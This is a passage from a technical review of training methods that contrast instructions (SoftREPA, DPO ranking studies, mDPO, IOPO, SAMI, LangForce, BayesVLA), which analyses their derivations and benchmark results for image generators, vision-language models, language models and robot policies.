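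Putting tokens into more layers also improved one metric while worsening another. With eight tokens per layer, going from four layers to seven raised CLIP from 0.266 to 0.269 but lowered ImageReward from 1.009 to 0.944.

### More objects than the prompt asked for

On GenEval, SoftREPA helped Stable Diffusion 3 with most kinds of prompt but made it much worse at counting. The last two columns show attempts to fix this, one by using fewer layers and one by adding a loss based on an object detector's count.

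| GenEval task | Original | Tokens in 5 layers | Tokens in 2 layers | 5 layers with counting loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Colours | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Colour attribution | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Position | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Counting | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Average, with single objects | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

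Lee and colleagues suggest that the tokens overemphasise the text, so the generator draws too many copies of whatever the prompt mentions. The choice of negatives could explain this. If the caption is "two dogs" and the other captions in the batch describe a kitchen and a skier, a picture of five dogs is at least as easy to match to its caption as a picture of two, so the loss rarely requires distinguishing two dogs from five.

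The SoftREPA paper describes the counting loss as improving accuracy without sacrificing overall quality, but the loss also removed nearly all of the other gains and left position slightly below the original model. RankDPO, which trains on generated images ranked by reward models, has a higher GenEval average than SoftREPA, at 0.74. SoftREPA scores higher on the two-object, colour, position and colour attribution tasks, but its average is lower because RankDPO scores 0.72 on counting.

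The tokens did better at image editing. Lee and colleagues added them to FlowEdit, which changes a picture by following the difference between the generator's predictions under the new caption and the old one. On the DIV2K photographs, they compared settings that altered the picture by about the same amount, a perceptual distance of about 0.15. ImageReward was 0.466 with the tokens and 0.380 without, and FID was almost equal. The guidance scale was 9 with the tokens and 13.5 without, which suggests that the tokens partly replaced guidance. Editing may also hide drift in the output marginal, since a change that affects both predictions equally cancels when FlowEdit subtracts them.

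### What the mutual information argument proves

*Mutual information* is the average PMI over pairs of images and captions. Lee and colleagues argue that their training increases it. They start from the PMI formula, estimate $p(x)$ by averaging $p(x|c)$ over the captions in a batch, and replace each log-likelihood with a denoising error, which is valid for an ideal denoiser. The result looks like the contrastive loss with its sign reversed, so lowering the loss should raise mutual information. They call this an explicit increase in the abstract, but conclude from the derivation only that the loss and mutual information are "closely related".

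The weaker wording is right, because the argument concerns real images paired with their captions. If $p_\theta(c|x)$ is the posterior computed from the generator, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\log\frac{p_\theta(c|x)}{p(c)}=I_{\text{data}}-\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(c|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(c|x)\big).$$

The mutual information of the dataset, $I_{\text{data}}$, is fixed, so training can only shrink the last term, which measures the classifier's error. The argument therefore supports the claim that training improves the classifier, but it doesn't establish how strongly the generator's own images depend on their prompts.

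In the three-output example, the left-hand side is 0.198 for both the true generator and the collapsed one, which produces N 99.3% of the time. But the mutual information between instructions and the generator's own outputs is 0.198 for the true generator and 0.002 for the collapsed one.

The bounded score weakens the argument further. Since $s$ lies between 0 and 1, the loss can't give one caption more than $e\approx2.7$ times the probability of another. With three wrong captions, the right one gets a probability of at most $e/(e+3)$, or 48%, even if the others are plainly false. The derivation uses the log-likelihood as the score, so it doesn't cover the loss that Lee and colleagues minimised.

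The SoftREPA paper doesn't report how often the generator picks the right caption before or after training. It also doesn't compare its tokens with tokens trained on the ordinary denoising loss alone. Its results are therefore evidence that contrasting captions can change generation with very few parameters, but only indirect evidence about the classifier.

### Why wrong rankings are hard to reverse

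Researchers have measured implicit scores more directly in language models, though these were trained by contrasting outputs, not instructions. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested how often a model gives the preferred answer a higher raw likelihood than the rejected one. Most preference-tuned models did so less than 60% of the time on common datasets. The researchers calculated that perfect optimisation would have brought most of these models well above 90%.

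They then followed three language models through DPO training. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the loss fell steadily, but when validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it originally ranked wrongly. Most of the progress came from widening the gap on pairs it already ranked correctly.

The reason is that DPO rewards improvement over the reference model, so the loss can fall while the ranking stays wrong. The same algebra applies to instruction contrasts. Let

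$$k=\log p_{\text{ref}}(x|c^-)-\log p_{\text{ref}}(x|c^+)$$

be the reference model's lead for the wrong instruction. The trained model's raw likelihoods rank the pair correctly only once the loss on that pair falls to

$$-\log\sigma(\beta k)$$

or lower. Every pair starts at a loss of 0.693. With $\beta=0.1$ and $k=20$, the loss must fall to 0.127 before the ranking flips, and with $k=50$ it must fall to 0.007. Training usually stops long before that.

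A diffusion classifier compares raw denoising errors, so a short run of contrastive training will probably leave many of its mistakes uncorrected, even as the average gap grows. The log-ratio could still be a better classifier than the raw likelihood, because it leaves out the reference model's mistake.

Differences in length explain part of the low accuracy in Chen and colleagues' tests. Preferred answers are often longer, and longer texts have lower total probabilities. The 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model trained with DPO ranked the preferred answer higher 42% of the time on raw likelihoods and 54% after dividing by length. An instruction contrast avoids this problem because it scores the same output under both instructions.

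### Sensitivity to exact wording

Razin, who also led the earlier *Unintentional Unalignment*, tested the log-ratio itself with Lin and colleagues in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). From each of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they trained two scorers on the same comparisons with the same loss. One scored answers by DPO's log-ratio. The other used an added linear layer, small in size, that computes a score from the model's internal representation of the whole answer. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the six models.

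| Training data | Test data | Linear layer | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Chat, with answers reworded or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | Maths | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The log-ratio can generalise, and it did better than the linear layer when both were trained on chat and tested on maths and code. But it did badly when the wording changed and the content stayed similar. In a simpler experiment, the models learned to prefer four phrases expressing agreement to four expressing disagreement. Both scorers ranked these phrases perfectly, and the linear layer also ranked paraphrases of them perfectly. The log-ratio ranked the paraphrases correctly only 2% of the time, so it nearly always preferred disagreement.

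According to Razin and colleagues, this happens because raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of other words that fit the same context, which are often its synonyms. The linear layer doesn't have this problem, because its scores don't have to add up to one and similar answers have similar internal representations.

Razin and colleagues cite a proof that, under simplifying assumptions like their own, the log-ratio generalises well to new prompts when the answers stay the same. A classifier learned from instruction contrasts should therefore generalise better to reworded instructions than to reworded outputs. It can still fail on reworded instructions if the wording has become a sign of editing, as happened with "chestnut grass" in CLIP. The analysis covers only text, so it doesn't show how far a diffusion model's classifier would generalise to unfamiliar pictures.

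### Accurate classifiers that can't generate

The same paper contains the clearest evidence that a better classifier doesn't necessarily generate better outputs. Razin and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. These routes are hard to find but easy to check. On new networks, the log-ratio ranked the valid route above an invalid one 99.3% of the time. When asked to generate routes, the model produced no valid ones, even for networks in its training data.

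They also prove that, in general, a model can become a perfect classifier without becoming a good generator. The log-ratio can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin $\delta$ without the total probability of correct answers growing by more than a factor of $\exp(\delta/\beta)$, which is about 7.4 when $\delta=0.2$ and $\beta=0.1$. A model that originally had one chance in a billion of answering correctly can therefore classify answers perfectly and still have fewer than eight chances in a billion of giving a correct one.

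Chen and colleagues found a less extreme split while training the Pythia model with DPO. Early in training, the model's ranking accuracy rose together with its win rate, the share of its answers that GPT-4 judged better than a baseline's. As the weights moved further from the reference model, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still decreasing. Weakening the reference model's role in the loss also made the two measures diverge.

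This supports a limited version of the claim that a better classifier generates better images. While the model stays close to its starting point, ranking and generation can improve together, perhaps because the model keeps most of the skills it learned in earlier training. Further from that point, ranking accuracy is a poor guide to image quality. Comparisons between different image generators offer no stronger support, since Stable Diffusion 3 Medium generates better images than its predecessors but was worse at classifying images from other sources.

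### Rewarding the generator with the posterior

Reinforcement learning offers a more direct route from classifier to generator. *PromptEcho* (2026) generates several pictures for a prompt and rewards each one by how well a vision-language model can predict the prompt from it:

$$R(x,c)=\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i}\log p_{\text{VLM}}(c_i\,|\,c_{<i},x,q).$$

Here $c_i$ is the $i$-th token of the prompt and $q$ is a fixed request to describe the image. A picture that omits an object makes the corresponding words harder to predict, which lowers its reward. The reward uses an instruction posterior from a separate, frozen model, so success would show that a good classifier can improve generation, but not that the generator contains one.

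A generator could also compute the reward from its own $p(c|x)$, but in the ideal case this adds no new information about which pictures fit which prompts. If training penalises departures from the reference model, the best solution is the guided distribution from the section on classifier guidance, and repeating the process would make the outputs steadily more stereotyped. The generator would also reinforce its own mistakes, such as the colour-attribution pictures that annotators rejected but Stable Diffusion 1.5 still matched to their prompts.

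### The missing measurement

Neither the TPO nor the SoftREPA experiments measure how often the generator picks the right caption for a new image before and after training. Krojer and colleagues do measure this accuracy, but their training also contrasts images and doesn't use a reference model, so their results can't isolate the effect of contrasting instructions.

A direct test would train two copies of one generator on the same images, one with only the true captions and one with mismatched captions added. Both copies and the original would then choose between captions for new images, with wrong captions written by people or by a different editing model. The test would ideally score these choices with both raw denoising errors and log-ratios, because training could improve the log-ratio while leaving the raw ranking wrong.

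Testing whether a better classifier leads to better images would require many checkpoints from several runs, with images sampled both with and without guidance. If gains in classifier accuracy predicted gains in prompt-following among checkpoints with similar FID, that would be reasonable evidence that the classifier was helping. Comparing one finished model with its starting point can't separate the classifier's effect from everything else the training changed.

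## Does it make language models and robots heed their instructions more closely?

An instruction often has several parts, and a model can do well in training while ignoring one of them. For example, a vision-language model answering a question about a picture receives both the question and the picture, and a robot receives a command and images from its cameras. One way to check whether training uses a part is to remove it and train again. If the results hardly change, that part wasn't contributing much.

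### Learning preferences without the picture

*MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used ordinary DPO to train Bunny, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, on 10,000 examples, each with a picture, a question and two ranked answers. A second model, trained the same way but with all the pictures removed, scored about as well as the first, or slightly better, on MMHalBench, a benchmark of questions about pictures that penalises invented details.

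They call the fault "unconditional preference". The model learns which answers people tend to prefer, without learning which answer fits the picture. Contrasting outputs allows this whenever the text alone, through a more careful tone for example, distinguishes the better answer from the worse one. The pictures in the preference data evidently helped DPO little, but the test covers one small model and one benchmark, and it doesn't show that the DPO-trained model ignores pictures when it answers questions.

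Their method, mDPO, adds an instruction contrast. Let $c^+$ be the question with the original picture, and $c^-$ the same question with a random crop of less than 20% of that picture. The loss has three parts:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta[h(x^+,c^+)-h(x^-,c^+)]\big)-\log\sigma\big(\beta[h(x^+,c^+)-h(x^+,c^-)]\big)-\log\sigma\big(\beta h(x^+,c^+)\big).$$

The first part is ordinary DPO. The second keeps the preferred answer fixed and contrasts the pictures, so the model can't infer the label from the text. The third is the anchor loss that Deng and colleagues also use to counter likelihood displacement.

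Wang and colleagues also removed the new parts one at a time. MMHalBench scores run from 0 to 6. The last column comes from another benchmark, Object HalBench, and gives the percentage of answers that mention an object that isn't in the picture.

| Training of Bunny | MMHalBench score | Share of answers with invented details | Answers with a missing object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 0.58 | 43.0 |
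| DPO | 2.28 | 0.56 | 44.3 |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 0.53 | 40.3 |
| DPO and picture contrast | 2.50 | 0.48 | 34.3 |
| All three parts (mDPO) | 2.96 | 0.42 | 27.0 |

This is fairly clean evidence that the instruction contrast helps, because every trained row uses the same questions, answers and original pictures. The contrast cut the missing-object rate by 10 points when added to DPO alone and by 13 when added to DPO with the anchor. On MMHalBench, the contrast and the anchor together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. This is consistent with the contrast teaching the model to use the picture but letting the probability of good answers drift, and the anchor limiting that drift.

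The most relevant gain was on questions with a false premise, which a model can reject only by checking the picture. The model scored 1.50 on these after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO, though each category has only a dozen questions. On questions about an object's attributes, the score fell from 3.25 to 3.08.

mDPO may reduce invented details partly because the answers mention fewer objects. On a third benchmark, AMBER, Bunny's answers covered 74.1% of the objects in the pictures after DPO and 67.4% after mDPO. Coverage also fell for the larger LLaVA-v1.5-7B, but only from 55.1% to 52.4%, while the share of answers with invented details dropped from 34.5% to 24.5%. Shorter lists of objects therefore seem unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

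The choice of negative picture mattered too. With unrelated pictures as negatives, 40.7% of Bunny's answers mentioned an object missing from the picture, compared with 27.0% with small crops. An unrelated picture is too easy to reject, as the theory of near misses suggests. But a crop is also easy to recognise as a crop, the shortcut Wu and colleagues warned about.

### What later multimodal work found

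Picture contrasts have since become a common addition to DPO. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the same loss, with one fixed answer and two pictures, to several negatives. *MCM-DPO* (2025), a method for writing image descriptions for web pages, contrasts the answer, the picture and the surrounding context separately. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the usual reason for adding picture contrasts, which is that ranking answers can't guarantee that a model reads the picture accurately.

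*PEA-DPO* (2026) distinguishes two faults. A model may give an answer nearly the same probability whichever picture it receives, or it may fail to produce the right answer even from the right picture. Contrasting pictures addresses only the first fault. If it raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.1% to 1% under the right picture and leaves it at 0.1% under the wrong one, the model has become more sensitive to the picture but will still almost always answer wrongly.

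Preference training can also make a model rely too much on one source of information. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) tested a model on text and images that contradicted each other, before and after DPO. In each training pair, the preferred answer was factual and the rejected one was supported by a misleading image. In one order of presentation, the model's bias towards the text grew from about 69 to 88 percentage points. In the other order, its bias towards the image fell only from 68 to 66. This suggests that a model can learn to discount images in general more easily than it can learn to weigh the evidence. It isn't evidence that DPO inherently neglects images, since the data deliberately penalised answers based on them.

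### Cancelling what belongs to one side

A two-way contrast removes some shortcuts by using two instructions and two outputs at once. Its score is

$$D=h(x_1,c_1)+h(x_2,c_2)-h(x_1,c_2)-h(x_2,c_1),$$

and the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta D)$. Each output appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does each instruction. Any part of $h$ that depends only on the output or only on the instruction therefore cancels.

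Suppose training has raised the log-probability of output $x_2$ by 5 under both instructions because it is fluent. It has also lowered everything under $c_2$ by 3 because $c_2$ sounds odd. A correct match adds 1. The log-ratios are then:

| | $c_1$ | $c_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | −3 |
| $x_2$ | 5 | 3 |

Comparing the two outputs under $c_1$ gives $1-5=-4$, which favours the wrong output. Comparing the two instructions for $x_2$ gives $3-5=-2$, which favours the wrong instruction. But $D=1+3+3-5=2$, the contribution of the two correct matches.

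The two-way contrast is also less exposed to the editor's habits. If each output depends only on its own instruction, then at the optimum

$$\beta D=\log\frac{p(x_1|c_1)\,p(x_2|c_2)}{p(x_1|c_2)\,p(x_2|c_1)}.$$

How often the editor writes each instruction doesn't appear, because both ways of pairing the outputs involve the same two instructions.

Because of the cancellation, $D$ can be positive even when training has raised the wrong output more than the right one under $c_1$, as in the table. A single two-way score also does not constrain the output marginal. In the earlier three-output example, with the reference model left out, $D$ is $\log 36$ for every generator that minimises the plain contrast, including the one that almost always produces the neutral output. Separate output contrasts, such as the first part of mDPO, do constrain the marginal, at least among the outputs they compare.

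### Changing one constraint in a long instruction

*IOPO* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used the two-way loss to teach language models to follow instructions with many constraints, such as a required tone, length, format and audience. It derives the loss from DPO's formula for the score, using the Bradley-Terry model to compare the total score of the two matched pairs with that of the two swapped pairs. Both totals include $\log Z(c_1)$ and $\log Z(c_2)$, so the normalisers that complicate a plain instruction contrast cancel exactly.

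They built the training data with Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a much larger model than the ones they trained:

1. Take an instruction $c_1$ and an answer $x_1$ that received full marks for following it.
2. Add, delete or revise constraints so that $x_1$ no longer complies, which gives $c_2$.
3. Generate an answer $x_2$ to the new instruction, and keep it only if it gets full marks.
4. Check that the matched and swapped pairs make sense as a group.

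The recipe can label a good answer as mismatched. If $c_2$ only adds a constraint to $c_1$, any answer that satisfies $c_2$ also satisfies $c_1$. If $c_2$ instead removes a constraint from $c_1$, $x_1$ will normally still satisfy $c_2$. The final check may have removed some of these cases.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On TRACE, their own benchmark, an answer is correct only if GPT-4o judges that it follows every constraint. IFEval contains 541 prompts whose constraints a program can check. The table gives percentage accuracy on the TRACE instructions that have several constraints and on IFEval under strict scoring.

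| Training | Qwen, TRACE | Qwen, IFEval | Llama, TRACE | Llama, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 51.6 | 52.9 | 74.3 |
| DPO on ordinary pairs | 67.2 | 52.7 | 69.2 | 71.5 |
| Output contrasts on the new data | 67.1 | 56.7 | 69.0 | 77.9 |
| Instruction contrasts on the new data | 66.7 | 55.1 | 69.6 | 77.3 |
| Two-way contrast (IOPO) | 68.9 | 59.9 | 70.7 | 78.2 |

IOPO beat DPO on every reported measure, including two further benchmarks, where it gained between 0.7 and 1.9 points. The large gains are on IFEval, and much of those gains comes from the new data. Switching DPO to that data accounts for 6.4 of the 6.7 points for Llama and 4.0 of the 7.2 for Qwen. Qwen's remaining 3.2 points are not far above the sampling error of about two points on each score.

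In the ordinary DPO pairs, the rejected answer is a deliberately worse one written by Qwen2-72B-Instruct. In the new data, it is a good answer to a slightly different instruction, so a model can't reject it merely for being bad. Contrasting outputs on this data therefore already forces the model to take the constraints into account.

Instruction contrasts alone did no better than output contrasts alone. On Qwen they did slightly worse on seven of the eight measures, and on Llama each did better on half the measures. This is unsurprising, because when the training set contains both instructions and both answers, the two methods start with the same update, as they do with the image-editing pairs in *VIBE*.

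The two-way version improved on both by one to three points in most cases, so scoring the four terms together may help. It needs twice the memory of DPO and 34 hours of training instead of 26. Zhang and colleagues also tried a less demanding version that drops one of the four terms, with loss $-\log\sigma\big(\beta[2h(x_1,c_1)-h(x_2,c_1)-h(x_1,c_2)]\big)$. It kept most of the advantage over DPO, scoring about half a point lower on average than the full method.

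### Constitutions as instructions

The instruction can also be a constitution, a short list of principles that the model should follow in every answer. In *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) hypothesise that a pretrained language model already has a weak statistical link between a written principle and the behaviour it describes. They designed a method, SAMI, to strengthen this link without human preference labels or example answers.

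A language model first writes principles and their opposites, such as being concise and being wordy, and combines them into constitutions. For each user query, the model in training then answers once under each constitution. With $n$ constitutions and their answers, training maximises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j}\left[\log\frac{p(x_j|c_j)}{\frac1n\sum_k p(x_k|c_j)}+\log\frac{p(x_j|c_j)}{\frac1n\sum_k p(x_j|c_k)}\right],$$

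where every probability is also conditional on the query. The first term contrasts answers under one constitution, and the second contrasts constitutions for one answer. Fränken and colleagues used two constitutions per query, so the objective reduces to four separate pairwise comparisons, with $\beta=1$ and no reference model.

The second term is a standard lower bound on the mutual information between constitutions and answers, so it has a firmer basis than the first, which Fränken and colleagues derive by assuming that all the sampled answers have the same marginal probability. They combine the two because this gives a more stable estimate.

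They trained Mistral-7B, a pretrained model without instruction tuning, on dialogue. GPT-4 then judged which of two answers better followed a constitution for helpful and harmless answers. After three rounds, the trained model won 66% of comparisons with the original on helpfulness queries and 77% on harmlessness queries. When a user asked how to pick a lock, for example, the original model listed the steps and the trained one recommended a locksmith. Against Mistral's own instruction-tuned version, the trained model won 54% and 57%, which is close to even given 250 queries per test.

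Fränken and colleagues also tested whether their training teaches a model to use constitutions in general or only the principles it has seen. They trained Llama-3-70B to write summaries under 15 varied principles, such as talking like a pirate, and held out five others. When the trained model reasoned about the principles before writing, it beat the original model in 68% of comparisons on the training principles and 67% on the held-out ones. Without the reasoning, the figures were 60% and 63%. Memorising the training principles would not have produced the gains on the held-out ones, so this is good evidence that the model learned to follow the constitution itself more closely.

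The SAMI result is weaker evidence for instruction contrast, because Fränken and colleagues didn't train a version with only one of the two terms or compare SAMI with ordinary fine-tuning on the same self-generated answers. A judge's preference for one answer over another also doesn't establish that either satisfies the constitution.

Training for too long made the model output "gibberish". The objective doesn't prevent this, because its value stays the same if the probability of every sampled answer falls equally under both constitutions. Fränken and colleagues avoided the problem by training very briefly. Each round starts from the original model, and the final Mistral model is only six gradient steps away from it. In early tests, an explicit penalty for changing the model's behaviour didn't help.

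### Robots that guess the command from the scene

A *vision-language-action model* controls a robot from camera images and a written command. Most of its training data come from people repeatedly demonstrating one task in one setting. If every scene with a cabinet is paired with the command "open the cabinet", a model can copy the demonstrations from the images alone.

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested for this by training a robot model with the commands hidden. The table compares its success rates, in percent, with those of the same model trained normally. LIBERO, RoboCasa and SimplerEnv are simulated benchmarks.

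| Benchmark | Scene and command | Scene only |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |
| RoboCasa | 47.8 | 44.7 |
| SimplerEnv | 55.2 | near 0 |

On four of the six benchmarks, the command makes little difference. The exceptions are LIBERO Goal, where one scene can go with several tasks, and SimplerEnv, whose simulated scenes look different from the real ones in the training data.

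The results support the claim that many benchmarks don't require language. Lian and colleagues take them as evidence for a broader claim, that standard models often ignore language, but the normally trained model scored 97.4% on LIBERO Goal, which it could not have done without using the commands.

Their theoretical argument uses conditional mutual information. Write $v$ for the scene, $c$ for the command and $x$ for the actions. Then

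$$I(c;x\,|\,v)=H(c|v)-H(c|x,v)\le H(c|v),$$

where $H(c|v)$ measures how uncertain the command remains once the scene is known. If the scene determines the command, this uncertainty is zero, and so is the information that the actions and the command share beyond the scene. If a scene goes equally often with two commands, they can share up to one bit.

To counteract this, Lian and colleagues propose to maximise the PMI between actions and command, given the scene:

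$$\log\frac{p(x|v,c)}{p(x|v)}=\log p(c|x,v)-\log p(c|v).$$

The left side compares a policy given the scene and the command with one given only the scene. It is high when adding the command makes the demonstrated actions more likely. In effect, it is an instruction contrast with the absence of a command as the negative.

However, a new loss can't add information that the data lacks. If the scene always determines the command, the true PMI of every demonstration is zero, and a model that gives a higher value doesn't match the data. The higher value may still be useful in new scenes, but the derivation doesn't guarantee that.

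### What LangForce trains

LangForce inserts 64 trainable tokens, called action queries, between a vision-language model and the network that produces the robot's movements. The vision-language model reads from left to right. In one branch the queries come after the scene and the command, so they can use both. In the other they come before the command, so they can use only the scene. Both branches learn to predict the demonstrated actions, and a third term stands in for the PMI:

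$$\log p(c\,|\,v,Q_v)-\text{sg}\big[\log p(c|v)\big].$$

Here $Q_v$ is the model's internal representation of the queries in the scene-only branch, and "sg" means that no gradient flows through the bracket.

This term differs from the derivation. The second part has no gradient, so training only raises the first, and $Q_v$ contains only information from the scene. As printed, the term therefore rewards the model for predicting the command from the scene, which is the link that causes the shortcut, according to the paper. The term doesn't include the demonstrated actions, and the model never receives a wrong command.

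The term could still help indirectly. Its gradient passes through the queries, which also feed the movement network, so it may push their representation to keep features that distinguish one command from another. Success rates on SimplerEnv show how much each change contributed:

| Version | Success on SimplerEnv (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 55.2 |
| with an added loss for predicting the command from the scene | 56.9 |
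| with action queries | 57.5 |
| with queries and both branches, but no ratio term | 61.3 |
| Full LangForce | 66.5 |

The queries and the second branch account for 6.1 points of the 11.3-point gain, and the ratio term accounts for the other 5.2. The ratio term's benefit depends on its weight. Tripling the weight from the chosen value brought the success rate back down to 61.6%.

The gains elsewhere were smaller in simulation but substantial on a real robot arm. LangForce scored 52.6% on RoboCasa, compared with 47.8% for the original model, and 99.4% on LIBERO Goal, compared with 97.4%. On the real arm, LangForce picked up the requested vegetable and put it in a basket in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the original model. With a block of a colour it had not handled in training, it succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, compared with 2 for the original.

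Lian and colleagues also report a direct measurement of the shortcut. On LIBERO Goal, the original model's average surprise at the correct command, given only the scene, was 8.51 nats per token, and LangForce raised it to 9.47. They interpret the increase as a sign that LangForce preserves a healthy uncertainty about the task. But the suite has only ten commands, so guessing among them would give an average surprise of at most 2.3 nats for a whole command. Both models are very bad at predicting the command's wording, and the difference between them is weak evidence of whether they rely on the scene.

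### Learning to act before learning to listen

Other researchers have tried to make robots more sensitive to commands without a contrastive loss. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, split the policy with Bayes' rule:

$$p(x|v,c)\;\propto\;p(x|v)\,p(c|v,x).$$

BayesVLA uses two factors. The first describes what a robot could sensibly do in the scene, and the second, an instruction posterior, identifies the actions that fit the command. The system learns them in order, first training an action generator without commands, then freezing it and training additional layers that take the command as input.

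They also show that the lowest achievable loss for a policy that isn't given the command exceeds that of a full policy by at most $H(c|v)$, the uncertainty about the command given the camera view. To estimate this uncertainty, they trained a classifier to predict the command from a single camera frame. The estimate was $1.6\times10^{-9}$ for their LIBERO data and 0.072 for a pick-and-place dataset with 75 commands. An overconfident classifier would make these estimates too low, but they suggest that ignoring the command raises training loss very little.

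Any remaining improvement in the second stage has to come from the command or from better use of the frozen visual features. Xu and colleagues train this stage on a separate half of the data to discourage the new layers from copying what the generator already does.

BayesVLA picked and placed familiar objects successfully in 84% of simulated trials and unfamiliar ones in 56%. The BayesVLA group measured 48% and 38% for π0.5, a leading robot model from Physical Intelligence. The gap is hard to interpret, partly because BayesVLA also uses AnyGrasp, a separate model trained on a large collection of grasps, to propose where to take hold of an object. In addition, when the group later tested π0.5 on the same benchmark, it scored 84% and 70%, which equals BayesVLA's result on familiar objects and exceeds it on unfamiliar ones.

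In one experiment, Xu and colleagues trained an explicit classifier on matching and mismatched commands and used its gradient to steer the command-free generator, as in classifier guidance. The classifier did well on the training data, but the steered robot failed every pick-and-place trial. They report that even mild changes from the training data made the classifier unreliable. This classifier was a separate network, not one implicit in the generator, but the experiment clearly shows that learning to reject wrong commands can fail to make a robot obey correct ones.

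*APT* (2026), by Xu, Zhu and colleagues, simplifies the approach. It also starts by training the action network on scenes alone, using half of its layers. It then adds the other half, gives all the layers the command, and continues training everything with the ordinary loss for copying demonstrations. The reasoning is that an untrained action network learns the visual shortcut first and sends harmful gradients into the vision-language model, whereas a network that can already move the robot is more likely to learn to use the command.

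Their ablation isolates this step well. With the same architecture and a trainable vision-language model, adding the first stage raised success from 56% to 84% on unfamiliar objects and from 66% to 92% on unfamiliar containers. The rise was smaller for familiar objects, from 88% to 98%.

APT also includes the most informative test of LangForce, on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the LIBERO tasks so that memorised movements fail. One change moves the objects without changing the command, and another names a different object in the same scene. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over four groups of tasks.

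| Model | Objects moved | Different object named |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21 | 1 |
| LangForce | 7 | 21 |
| APT, action gradients kept out of the vision-language model | 20 | 18 |
| APT, everything trained together | 27 | 28 |

LangForce responded to changed commands far more often than π0.5 did, but coped worse when objects moved. Xu and colleagues suggest that it relies so heavily on the command that it neglects the scene. That is plausible, but LangForce and π0.5 differ in much more than the ratio term, and the test didn't include LangForce's own starting model. APT's extensive pretraining on robot data may also explain part of its lead. Still, the result shows that a robot can become more responsive to commands without training that contrasts one command with another. Every model in the table failed most of these altered tasks, so a near-perfect LIBERO score doesn't show that a model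 can handle such changes.

### Giving the model a reason to read the instruction

Lian and colleagues themselves consider better data the more fundamental solution. They recommend demonstrations in scenes that allow several tasks, where only the command indicates which one to perform. The results on LIBERO Goal support this view, since its data contained such scenes and ordinary training was enough to make the model use the command.

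This makes it hard to separate the effect of contrasting instructions from the effect of collecting the pairs, because a near-miss instruction with its own correct output is useful training data under almost any loss. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on both matched pairs from IOPO's data without any contrast, and those models did worse than IOPO. Showing the model wrong combinations of instruction and output therefore seems to help, but in their experiments it didn't matter much whether the comparison varied the output or the instruction.

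mDPO gives stronger evidence that the instruction contrast itself helps, because the only new material is a crop of a picture already in the data. The crop comes with no new answer, so ordinary fine-tuning could not have used it in the same way.

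## Is recognising the instruction the same as following a specification?

Suppose instruction S asks for a short answer and instruction U sets no limit on length. Every answer under S is short, and so are half of the answers under U. If the two instructions are equally common, a short answer gives

$$p(S|\text{short})=\frac{1\times\frac12}{1\times\frac12+\frac12\times\frac12}=\frac23,\qquad p(U|\text{short})=\frac13.$$

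But a short answer complies fully with both instructions. *Compliance* means that an answer satisfies an instruction, and one answer can satisfy many instructions even though the generator was given only one of them.

This difference matters when training rewards outputs for being recognisable. For example, the guided distribution at strength 1 weights each output by $p(x|c)^2/p(x)$. Averaged over both instructions, 75% of answers are short. Under U, short answers therefore get a weight of $0.5^2/0.75\approx0.33$ and long ones $0.5^2/0.25=1$, so the share of long answers rises from 50% to 75%. At strength 3 it would be 96%. Under S, nothing changes. Every answer complies both before and after training, but the model gives more long answers under U, only because they are easier to tell apart from answers under S.

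The plain instruction contrast gives the same result. With an exact reference model and $\beta=1$, it makes short answers four times as probable under S as under U. Since S allows only short answers, their probability is 1 under S and 1/4 under U.

Fränken and colleagues report a length bias in SAMI, their method for contrasting constitutions. DPO also has a length bias, so this mechanism may not be the cause.

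### Clauses that rarely change the answer

A *specification* is a long document of clauses about how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. Most clauses have no bearing on most conversations. Suppose we contrast a specification with a copy that lacks one clause, and that clause changes the answer completely in one conversation out of 1,000 and not at all in the others. The average contrast loss is then 0.6931 for a model that ignores the clause and 0.6925 for a model that follows it perfectly.

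Contrasting the two copies on the other 999 conversations can also do harm. Both copies lead to the same distribution of answers in those conversations, so the ideal log-ratio is the same under both. But in a finite dataset each answer is paired with only one copy, and the loss keeps falling as the model learns to associate accidental features of the answer with that copy. Training should therefore not contrast two specifications on a case where they agree.

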